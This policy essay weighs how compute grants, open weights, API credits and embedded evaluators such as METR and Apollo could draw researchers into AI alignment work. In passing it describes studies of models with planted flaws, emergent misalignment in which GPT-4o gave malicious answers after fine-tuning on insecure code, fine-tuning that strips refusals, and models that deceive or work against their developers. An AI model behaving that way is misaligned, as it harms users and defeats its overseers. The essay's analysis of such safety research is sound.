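Some experiments fit in memory but take too long. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s, for instance, would take 170 days, or 16,320 GPU-hours. A team that wanted to train such a model from scratch and watch how deception develops would use nearly the whole grant on one run, leaving 960 GPU-hours to study the result. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would need roughly ten times the compute.

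Most of the alignment experiments described so far would fit within this grant. The main exceptions are those that train large models from scratch and those that need a closed model's activations.

### Designing a grant that researchers can use

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours, spread over three months, equals fewer than five GPUs running continuously. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had four. The award is still an improvement, because Isambard-AI's chips are newer and faster than most of the GPUs those academics had, and it is a big improvement for somebody with no GPUs.

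AIRR's routes also leave out some mid-sized academic projects. An academic who needs 17,280 GPU-hours is over the limit for Gateway, even with the one-off 50% top-up that UKRI allows, and well below the minimum for the open access call. The route for up to 20,000 hours is only for small and medium-sized organisations, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. She could split her project into two applications, but each has to stand alone. A funder could help by covering only projects in this range.

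The type of hardware affects how soon a newcomer can start. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips combine a GPU with an Arm processor, so software built for Intel or AMD processors may need rebuilding. For a first grant, the funder should probably offer whatever hardware its applicants already use, even if a newer chip would give more computing per pound.

Three months can also be too short. UKRI will not defer the start date once it has made an award, so a student who spends six weeks getting her code to run has lost half her time. CAIS approves projects for one or two periods of about four months, with reviews soon after the main machine learning conference deadlines, which suits people who are writing papers. They can also ask for an extension. In an earlier call, UKRI treated the first month as a trial for inexperienced users and released the full award only once the work had proved feasible. A six-month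 grant with a small allowance in the first month would give newcomers time to learn without tying up many GPUs.

An uncapped allowance may be of little use if the queue is long. CAIS tells users that a job's priority on its cluster depends on the job's size, how long it has waited and how much compute its group has used recently. Large jobs wait longer. If 40 groups each wanted eight GPUs in the week before a conference deadline, they would need 320, but the cluster has 256. CAIS warns that reserving GPUs may be impossible in the weeks before deadlines.

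CAIS also stops any job after 48 hours unless its staff approve a longer one. An 18-day training run would have to save its progress and restart eight times. An experienced engineer can automate this in an afternoon, but a newcomer may lose several days' work before learning how.

Researchers also need storage, which is easy to overlook. CAIS gives each user 500 GB by default, enough for three copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. A researcher who wants to follow how a planted flaw develops during fine-tuning might need to save twenty copies. Activations take up even more room. A Llama-style model of that size has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token, so saving them all at 16 bits takes 1.3 MB per token. At that rate, 500 GB holds the activations for about 380,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. CAIS usually decides on requests for more storage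 within two or three days, and it keeps shared copies of popular models so that users don't each have to store their own.

Laboratories also need people to run their experiments. CAIS has a team that answers users' questions, and NAIRR's new centre will offer training and support. But neither AIRR route pays a salary, and other grants are getting harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. A funder with £100,000 for a laboratory might do better to spend £35,000 on eight GPUs for 90 days and the rest on an engineer, rather than spending it all on three times as many GPUs.

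### A topic condition that is hard to fake

CAIS's rules are stricter than a general request for "safety research". They exclude work that improves general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on typical tasks, and work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. For example, they would exclude a method that reduces wrong medical answers by training the model on more medicine, but might allow one that trains the model to express uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong.

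CAIS approves each project separately, asks for a research update at every review and can suspend anyone who uses the GPUs for something else. These checks make it riskier to relabel other work as safety research, but a determined applicant could still write a good safety proposal and spend the GPU hours on a related capabilities question.

Relabelling takes more work under the Alignment Project. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks developing their proposals with a research sponsor, and AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on agreed milestones. An applicant with no interest in alignment would have to pretend otherwise to a specialist for a month, then produce alignment results before being paid.

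A compute funder could release GPU-hours in the same way, as a team reports results that only an alignment project would produce. It might ask an interpretability group to report by the second month how many planted flaws its method finds in a set of test models. A laboratory that did this just to get the compute would at least have done some alignment research. The milestones should not depend on success, though, or an honest team whose method failed would lose its GPUs.

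### Whether the programmes drew people in

CAIS's papers and the Alignment Project's many applicants are weak evidence that support draws people into alignment, because neither count separates researchers who changed topic from those who would have done the same work anyway.

CAIS's admission rules make the second explanation more likely for its cluster. Its application form was "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited. New outside users now need a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences before they can apply, so they have chosen the topic before they get the GPUs. Free compute may have encouraged a few of them to seek the grant, but the grant itself is a more obvious attraction. CAIS also gives limited access to some people in training programmes. They are easier to influence, but they have usually shown an interest in safety already by joining.

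A few papers suggest movement from neighbouring fields. CAIS lists work on two computer security topics, detecting Android malware and finding vulnerabilities in source code. The researchers may have moved on to the safety of AI systems after using the cluster, or they may have been given access under a broad definition of safety. Only their publications from before and after they joined could show which.

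The evidence of newcomers is stronger for the Alignment Project. Its grantees include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study incentives and information and will now apply their theoretical work to controlling AI systems. At Stanford, the physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what a model will learn. These researchers seem to be applying methods they already knew to a new problem, which fits Myers's finding that money tied to a topic attracts scientists whose work is already close to it.

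Compute probably didn't attract the economists, who mostly need time and assistants. AISI offered cash, credits and expert advice together, so nobody can tell how many of the 800 applicants would have applied for the credits alone. Still, the number of applications suggests that many researchers already had an alignment project in mind but lacked the means to do it. A funder could support more of these researchers without persuading anybody to change topic.

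NAIRR and AIRR provide even less evidence. UKRI gives priority to people who have not used its supercomputers before, but a first-time user can keep studying the same topic. UKRI also chooses partly at random among good applications, which would make it unusually easy to compare winners with losers later.

The safety-only cluster has probably served mostly people who already worked on safety or something close to it. That can still be valuable, since an established group may do better research with a free GPU than a newcomer would. But a funder should then judge the programme by the additional research it leads to, and not claim to have enlarged the field.

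### The objection that safety compute feeds capabilities

Some critics worry that giving compute to safety researchers also helps make AI more capable. The researchers may discover methods that companies use to improve their products, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Students who learn to train large models on a safety grant can take that skill to any employer. The vulnerability research on the CAIS cluster poses a similar problem, because a tool that finds weaknesses in code can help attackers as well as defenders.

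Defenders of such grants can reply that the amounts are tiny compared with what companies have. At 30% utilisation, all 256 of CAIS's GPUs would perform about 7.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so they would need more than 130 years to match one of the largest training runs of 2025. But for an academic who had four GPUs, access to eight more triples her compute. The same hardware therefore adds much more to academic safety research than to the race for larger models.

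The argument from scale is a good answer to the worry about hardware but a poor one to the worry about ideas, because a method that a student discovers on eight GPUs may work on 100,000, and companies can read her paper. CAIS's ban on capabilities work addresses the worry about ideas better, though reviewers have to guess what a project will lead to. Reviewers could also ask teams to test every new method on both general and safety benchmarks. If a method raised both scores by the same amount, the funder would have reason to be wary of extending the project.

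Assessing the objection also requires considering what would happen otherwise. The British government gives some start-ups up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, and Amazon gives universities chips for generative AI of any kind. Refusing compute to alignment researchers would not stop either program, and some of those researchers might move to capabilities projects that offered GPUs.

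A laboratory can use a compute grant for alignment work it already does, just as it can with cash tied to a topic. Suppose it already uses 8,760 of its own GPU-hours a year on alignment. If it moves those runs to the funder's cluster and uses the freed hours for capabilities research, a grant of 17,280 GPU-hours adds only 8,520 to its alignment work.

The funder can limit this by paying for experiments that the laboratory could not have run on its own machines. For example, a laboratory whose only GPUs are four gaming cards with 24 GB each can't fit a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits in their memory. A grant for work on a model of that size would free hardly any of the laboratory's own GPU hours, and the funder could check the model's size in the cluster's logs.

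## Releasing model weights

After a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, whereas a funder can allocate a GPU-hour only once. One release can therefore lower the cost of access for thousands of researchers, including people who would never apply for a grant. The developer has very little control over what they then study.

### What researchers do with weights

Miller and colleagues read about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, such as Llama 2 or Mistral, in the title or abstract. They kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights, though 16 of these are duplicates because some papers used more than one family. For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used closed models. All 129 papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. The team therefore searched separately for fine-tuning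 examples and found eight, all on older OpenAI models.

These papers include eight uses of models. Five require the weights, two mostly require them, and one, prompting, does not.

| Use | A possible use in alignment research | Share of the 258 papers | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Planting a hidden flaw for auditors to find | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Looking for signs of deception in a model's activations | 27% | Mostly |
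| Compression | Checking whether a shrunken model keeps its safeguards | 27% | Yes |
| Modification | Editing the layers that control refusals | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pre-training | Testing how a large body of new text changes behaviour | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Checking whether safety training survives when two models are merged | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Very little | 1% | Yes |
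| Prompting | Testing whether a model flatters its users | Not counted | No |

*Uses and shares from Miller and colleagues. The alignment examples are illustrative, and the shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used weights in several ways.*

The team excluded papers that just prompted an open model, so the shares cover only research that needed weights. They don't measure how much of all language model research would end if developers stopped releasing weights.

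Some companies offer limited fine-tuning and examination of their models through an API, without releasing the weights. In June 2025, OpenAI's service let a researcher upload up to 512 MB of training data, choose among three training methods and adjust a few settings. The researcher could follow the model's overall error during training but could not see which weights changed. OpenAI had halved the data limit from 1 GB while Miller and colleagues were doing their study, which would have caused problems for anyone midway through a project that needed more.

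Researchers can still get some important safety results from a limited service. Miller and colleagues describe a team that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API on a handful of harmful examples and found that the model became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's API to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

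Explaining that result required access to model weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the behaviour in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough for almost any laboratory to run. Members of the same team then found a direction in one model's activations and suppressed much of the bad behaviour by removing it. An outsider with only API access could have discovered the problem but could not have found or removed that direction.

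Alignment is a small part of what people do with weights, though. Miller and colleagues sorted papers by how they used the weights, not by purpose, so they give no figure for alignment, but many of their examples are about making models more capable. Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, often to improve its Chinese, mathematics or chemistry. Others made models smaller or faster. One team modified GPT-2 to handle long texts with less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the team's method.

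### Whether a release moves research

Google released the language model BERT with its weights in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the NeurIPS papers that investigated or built on BERT or two closely related models, leaving out papers that used them only for comparison. They found 20 papers in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021.

The number of papers about BERT more than tripled, but the conference was also growing, and their share of its papers only doubled, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Had the share stayed at 1.4%, there would have been about 32 such papers in 2021, so the conference's growth accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase. There is also no comparison group, and some of these researchers would probably have studied another language model if Google had not released BERT.

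The release of BERT's weights created at least one research topic. Researchers began studying the model's internals to find out what it had learned about grammar and meaning, and the work soon became common enough to get its own name, "BERTology". It is close to what alignment researchers now call interpretability, and hardly any of it would have been possible through an API that returned only text.

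*Constructing BERT Models* (Cao and Li, 2026) studied 4,208 papers on BERT and its descendants, using citations to work out how many steps separated each model from the original. Papers on later generations covered fewer subjects each, had larger teams and received fewer citations. One would expect this when people adapt a released model to one application after another, such as biomedical text or financial news. Research on BERT as a whole did not necessarily become narrower, because a paper about one narrow application can still bring in somebody from a new field.

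Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tried to measure the effect of Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. LLaMA was then one of the most capable models with downloadable weights. Habibi counted people's weekly contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, over 21 weeks around the release. He compared about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code for language model papers with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI.

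His main estimate is that the activity of language model researchers rose by 120% relative to the comparison group. The rise was 135% for academics and 89% for people in industry. Across his methods, the overall estimate ranged from 40% to 140%.

These percentages are much larger than the change in total activity because Habibi divided each person's contributions by that person's own earlier average, which gives a lot of weight to people who had been doing very little. If one researcher goes from one contribution a week to four and another goes from 40 to 41, their average increase is about 151%, but together they contribute only about 10% more. Habibi found about 0.8 extra contributions per person per week, and another of his regressions seems to put the rise at only about 13%.

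Habibi's selection of language model researchers is also a problem. He used papers posted from 2019 onwards and collected his data in January 2024, so the group apparently includes people whose first language model paper came out months after LLaMA. Those people would have been busy writing code in the spring of 2023 whether or not they used LLaMA. The Kinect study has the same problem with newcomers, whom Furman and Teodoridis also selected by what they did after the launch.

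Habibi is cautious about claiming that the release caused the increase. Activity was already rising somewhat beforehand, and he had no data on who used LLaMA. GPT-4 also came out less than three weeks later, although he still found an increase, though a smaller one, when he ended the analysis just before then. He measured only the volume of activity, so a researcher who wrote twice as much code on her old topic would count the same as one who had moved to alignment.

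### What happened when scientists got access to restricted mice

Genetics offers a better test of whether opening access to a tool changes research. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2008), Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied two kinds of genetically engineered mice over which the chemical company DuPont held patent rights. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a gene on or off in one tissue, and Oncomice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. Even for academics, DuPont's licences were expensive and gave the company claims on later discoveries.

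In 1998 and 1999, DuPont agreed with the National Institutes of Health to let academics have the mice under a simple, free licence, with the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository, supplying them. Scientists had already described these mice in papers, so Murray and colleagues could track how often other scientists cited each paper before and after the change. They compared these citations with citations to papers about mice that had been freely available all along.

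*Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives results for 2,171 mouse papers, 130 of which described Cre-lox mice or Oncomice.

| Citations to the newly opened mice | Change relative to other mice |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| Cre-lox mice | +47% |
| Oncomice | +27% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +14%, not clearly different from zero |
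| From papers with keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| From papers without new keywords | −8%, not clearly different from zero |

Nearly all the growth came from new people and new uses. It was larger for Cre-lox mice, which few academics could get before 1998, than for Oncomice, which academics already shared informally. However, the 47% figure is based on only 28 papers. Allowing for different trends in the two groups also reduces the immediate rise in all citations from 30% to about 15%, with further growth of around 5% a year.

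In the journal version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the number of new mice inventors made once they had to share them.

"New" here means new to a particular mouse, so a cancer researcher who switched from one mouse to another would count as a newcomer without having changed her topic. The study is therefore good evidence that open access leads to more varied uses of a tool, but weaker evidence that it moves individual scientists between fields. It also gives no reason to expect them all to move in the same direction.

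The difference between the two kinds of mice suggests that the value of releasing a model's weights depends on which models are already open. The first capable open model let researchers study whole topics that had been out of reach. A researcher who can already choose among dozens gains much less from one more, unless it has something the others lack.

Language model papers that use open models tend to cover different topics from those that use closed ones. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Position*, examined 6,198 papers posted by June 2024 that named specific models. Closed models were more popular in research on computers and society and on human-computer interaction, while open models were more popular in machine learning. This pattern doesn't show that releasing weights changed anyone's topic, because researchers also choose models to suit topics they already have. For example, someone studying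 how students use a chatbot doesn't need its weights.

### The turn to Qwen

The most recent figures on which models researchers use come from Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* He searched the text of 21.3 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself, rather than just mentioning one or using it to polish the prose. (He trained a classifier to tell use from mention, and it was right about 89% of the time.)

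About 40% of these papers used only one family of models. Among them, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while the share using open-weight families reached 44.0%. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made up half of that 44.0%. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, and the French company Mistral's models were at 0.8%. Of the papers that used several families in 2026, 87.2% included at least one open model.

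It would be easy to read this as a victory for open science, but Dunivin doesn't think it is one. After adjusting for date and field, he estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open models the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. If Chinese academics had simply come to value openness, they should have used more Llama as well. Quality, price, language and habit probably matter more. (Dunivin could identify a country for only about 40% of the Qwen papers from 2026, so these comparisons are rougher than the totals.)

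A funder who pays for a new open model therefore can't count on researchers using it just because it is open. The model has to be good or do something that Qwen doesn't.

Relying on one model family has already caused trouble in research on reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program marks its answer correct. Many academics tested new versions of this method on Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards often brought no improvement in Llama or OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

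Shao and colleagues attribute this to training of almost any kind strengthening the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning by writing out code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had probably seen the test questions in training. Given the first 60% of a question from the same test, a Qwen model could complete the rest exactly more than half the time, while a Llama model could do so about 4% of the time. Under either explanation, some papers that seemed to report a better training method had instead measured a peculiarity of one model family.

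Alignment researchers could make the same mistake. A method that finds flaws planted in Qwen models may fail on models with a different training history, and if everyone tests on Qwen, nobody will find out. A funder can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by asking grantees to repeat their main result on a second model family.

### Releases designed for research

Most open models come from companies that want to attract customers or developers. A few come from people who wanted to help others study how models work, and those releases usually include more than the final weights.

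*Pythia*, released by the non-profit group EleutherAI in 2023, is a set of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on text in the same order and published 154 saved copies of each from different points in training, so researchers can check when a behaviour first appears and whether it appears sooner in larger models. Few academic laboratories could afford to train the larger models, but anyone can download them and their saved copies for free.

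OLMo came out in 2024 with its training text and code as well as its weights. This lets researchers investigate where a behaviour came from, which they can't do with Qwen or Llama because the developers of those models keep the training data private. Anyone can also search OLMo's training text for test questions, which can settle disputes like the one over Qwen's test scores.

*Gemma Scope*, which Google DeepMind released the same year, is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for looking inside Google's open Gemma 2 models. Each is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", which ideally stand for things a person can recognise, such as a programming language or an insult. DeepMind said making them took about 15% of the compute it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

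A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, that is about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 15% of it is 6.5 × 10^22. On A100s at 30% utilisation, this 15% would take roughly 190,000 GPU-hours, or £380,000 at £2 an hour, which is a lot for a university. Eleven of the eight-GPU grants would barely cover it. Even if only 50 laboratories use the tools, the cost is £7,600 for each.

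The models with planted flaws that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made for *AuditBench* belong in this group too. Making a convincing flawed model takes skill and many failed attempts, so a laboratory that wants to test an auditing method saves months by starting from an existing one. These models help safety research in particular, much as the Kinect helped research on motion sensing.

It is harder to say how much research followed. Well over a thousand papers cite Pythia, but many used it only as a small model for testing compression methods or faster ways of training. There seems to be no published count of how many were about alignment, or of how many authors were new to it. Individual examples are easy to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), one of the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular, used Pythia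 models. In 2025 another group trained five sizes of Pythia nine more times each to see which findings depended on the random starting weights. Most of these researchers were probably interested in how models work before they used Pythia.

Researchers may also stay with a method too long because its tools are free. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and the team made work on them a lower priority. Work on the method continued, and that December Google released a second, larger set of autoencoders for its next models. But a doctoral student who chose her topic because the tools were free may have struggled to judge whether they were worth using.

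### Objections to releasing weights

The most serious objection is misuse. A company can block a user who asks its API for help with a weapon, and can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once the weights are public it can do neither, and fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals for very little money. An API that allows fine-tuning has some of the same weakness, as the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, but the company can still inspect the training data and close the account.

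Defenders of open release answer that a model's risks should be compared with what a malicious person could already do using search engines and existing open models. This is a fair reply unless the model is much better at biology or hacking than anything already available.

A more promising response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training, with little loss of other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and it is uncertain whether the method would work in a far larger model.

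Deciding whether to release weights is usually easier for a funder of academic alignment research than it is in the wider debate, because the releases most clearly useful for alignment carry very little risk of misuse. Pythia is much weaker than models anyone can already download, and a half-billion-parameter model that gives malicious advice isn't competent at it.

The second objection is that releasing weights speeds up capabilities research, and the papers that Miller and colleagues collected support it. A release helps someone who wants to make a model better at chemistry as much as someone who wants to interpret it. A possible reply is that companies will keep releasing general-purpose models whatever a funder does, so paying for another would add little to capabilities research. But it would add equally little to alignment research, which is a reason to spend the money instead on model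 copies saved during training, interpretability tools and flawed test models.

Others object that open models are behind the frontier, so alignment researchers who depend on them study outdated problems. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. That figure is now a year old, and developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, so the gap in less-tested abilities may be wider.

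Some lag is likely to persist because developers have good reasons to keep their best models closed. Habibi examined 86 models and found that for every 10 points by which a model beat the best open model on a 100-point knowledge test, its developer was 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to release the weights. Large technology companies were about 21 percentage points more likely than other companies to release a given model, perhaps because they have more products that benefit when outsiders improve it.

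A lag of a few months matters less to academics than it might seem. A typical project takes about a year from idea to publication, so even a student who starts with the newest closed model will publish on an old one. By then its developer may have withdrawn it, in which case nobody can repeat her experiment. Methods developed on weaker models can also carry over to stronger ones, although researchers have to test whether they do.

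The objection is much stronger when the question is about one particular closed model, as it might be for the hypothetical deception laboratory. An open model with similar test scores had different training data and safety training, so it may have different faults.

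## Giving API credits and deeper access to closed models

Open models cannot always replace closed ones in research, and researchers can study a closed model only on its developer's terms. Most pay for API access like any other customer, and some get free credits. A few outsiders get far more, including access to unreleased models and desks in the company's offices.

### Who gives researchers credits

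Anthropic began letting some safety researchers use Claude in 2022, before selling it to anyone, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It now gives each researcher it accepts $1,000 in API credits (Anthropic, *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for a wider range of topics.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
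| Amount | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | $1,000, and more in rare cases |
| Topics | Alignment, interpretability, robustness, misuse, fairness, effects on society, work with other disciplines | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Review | Every three months | Every month |
| Models | Public models only | Public models only |
| Exemption from the usage policy | None | None |

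Neither company states how many researchers it supports. Anthropic reports thousands of applications a month, though many applicants may simply want free credits.

OpenAI favours researchers with little money or institutional support, who are the most likely to need $1,000. But according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants wait four to six weeks after each quarterly review, so someone who applies in early July may not receive credits until November. A student who moves to another university can't take her credits with her.

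Google's Gemini Academic Program has also offered credits and higher usage limits for research on subjects such as model evaluation and scientific discovery. Its restrictions on topic are much looser than Anthropic's.

OpenAI makes a far larger offer to academics outside safety research, giving 100,000 of them free use of its most advanced models through 2027, mainly for science and mathematics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Anthropic has a separate credit programme for science, focused on biology. These offers give a chemist more reason to stay in chemistry and could easily outweigh $1,000 for alignment.

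### What $1,000 covers

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. This section assumes prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Prices change often and vary a lot between models; Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 cost a fifth as much.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model flatters its users. She writes 500 descriptions of a quarrel, words each in four ways and sends every version to the model five times, which produces 10,000 responses. Each prompt has 600 tokens and each response has 400. A second model then grades the responses, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 100 for each one.

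At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, generating the responses costs $130 (6 million input and 4 million output tokens), and grading them costs $100 (15 million input and 1 million output tokens). The whole evaluation costs $230 per model, so a $1,000 grant would cover four models.

Many recent models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for these as output. With 3,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the same evaluation costs $980.

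Tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, can cost much more. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each step adds 1,500 tokens to the record, 500 of which the model writes. The model rereads the whole record at every step, so it reads 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.23 million tokens per run.

| Evaluation | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short answers | 21 million | 5 million | $230 |
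| 10,000 answers with reasoning | 21 million | 35 million | $980 |
| 1,000 agent runs | 1,230 million | 20 million | $6,650 |
| 1,000 agent runs with stored input | 1,230 million | 20 million | about $1,460 |

*The last row assumes that storing new input costs 1.25 times the normal price and rereading it costs a tenth.*

These figures leave out failed attempts. *Latent Introspection* used about four-fifths of its GPU time on preliminary runs and abandoned designs. At that ratio, the $230 evaluation would cost $1,150 in total. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both charged half price for jobs that can wait up to a day.

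$1,000 in credits almost certainly won't change what a professor with a healthy grant works on. It might well lead a doctoral student who would otherwise pay with her own money to try a safety question. But the project will still take weeks of her time, which the credits don't reduce.

### Levels of access beyond prompting

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed what safety research requires and interviewed researchers about it. They proposed research APIs that would let outside researchers do more with a model than ordinary customers can, while the developer kept the weights.

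Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that prompting alone misses serious faults. An auditor who can see inside a model can calculate how changing each part of a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to find a prompt that produces one, while an auditor with only an API has to guess. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They suggested that companies could protect their secrets by having auditors work on site under contract.

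There are several levels between prompting and a copy of the weights, though developers don't offer them in any fixed order.

| Access | What the researcher gets | A question she could study |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The chance of each possible next token | How close did the model come to a harmful answer? |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on her own examples | How easily does safety training wear off? |
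| Raw chain of thought | The model's unedited reasoning text | Does the reasoning mention deceiving the user? |
| A model without safeguards | Answers it would normally refuse to give | What could a criminal do if the safeguards failed? |
| Activations | The model's internal numbers | Does it represent a statement as false while asserting it? |
| On-site study | Training records and conversations with staff | Did training reward the bad behaviour? |

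Token probabilities are a small addition that can save a lot of sampling. If a model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. At the prices above, that costs $390 for a single prompt. With token probabilities, one query might be enough, though APIs that provide them often list only the few most likely tokens. Asking the model how likely it was to say something is no substitute because, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out, its reply may not match the probabilities it computed.

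Anthropic's credits don't provide any of the deeper levels of access. The company reserves unreleased models for very few testing partners, and in March 2026 its only fine-tuning service was a preview through Amazon. OpenAI lists interpretability among the research topics its credits support, although its public API doesn't expose a model's internals.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Specialist organisations have had deeper access to closed models for some time. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought. Each developer decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

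In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions, and METR can object to the redactions in public.

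METR's first assessment under that arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors. Readers know the evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

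OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, and their access was narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed.
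- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-level access, and that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

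Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

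Embedded evaluation may make AI companies more accountable, but it does very little to bring academics into alignment research. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have 12 people in total. METR and Apollo already worked on safety, and a professor in another field could not apply for a place.

Newcomers don't need deep access to closed models to get started, because their first projects seldom require it. Fellows in Anthropic's own safety programme mostly use open models and public APIs, and over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, according to Anthropic.

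### Models that change or disappear

Developers regularly update closed models and withdraw old ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. But every number in the test was prime, and GPT-4 had gone from almost always answering "prime" to almost always answering "not prime", so its score fell sharply although it may have been no worse at mathematics. Researchers can't repeat the test on the two GPT-3.5 versions because OpenAI has withdrawn them.

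A closed product also contains more than a language model. It may have hidden instructions, a search tool and filters that block certain answers. If a researcher finds that one company's product refuses more harmful requests than another's, she can't tell whether the first company trained its model better or just added a stricter filter.

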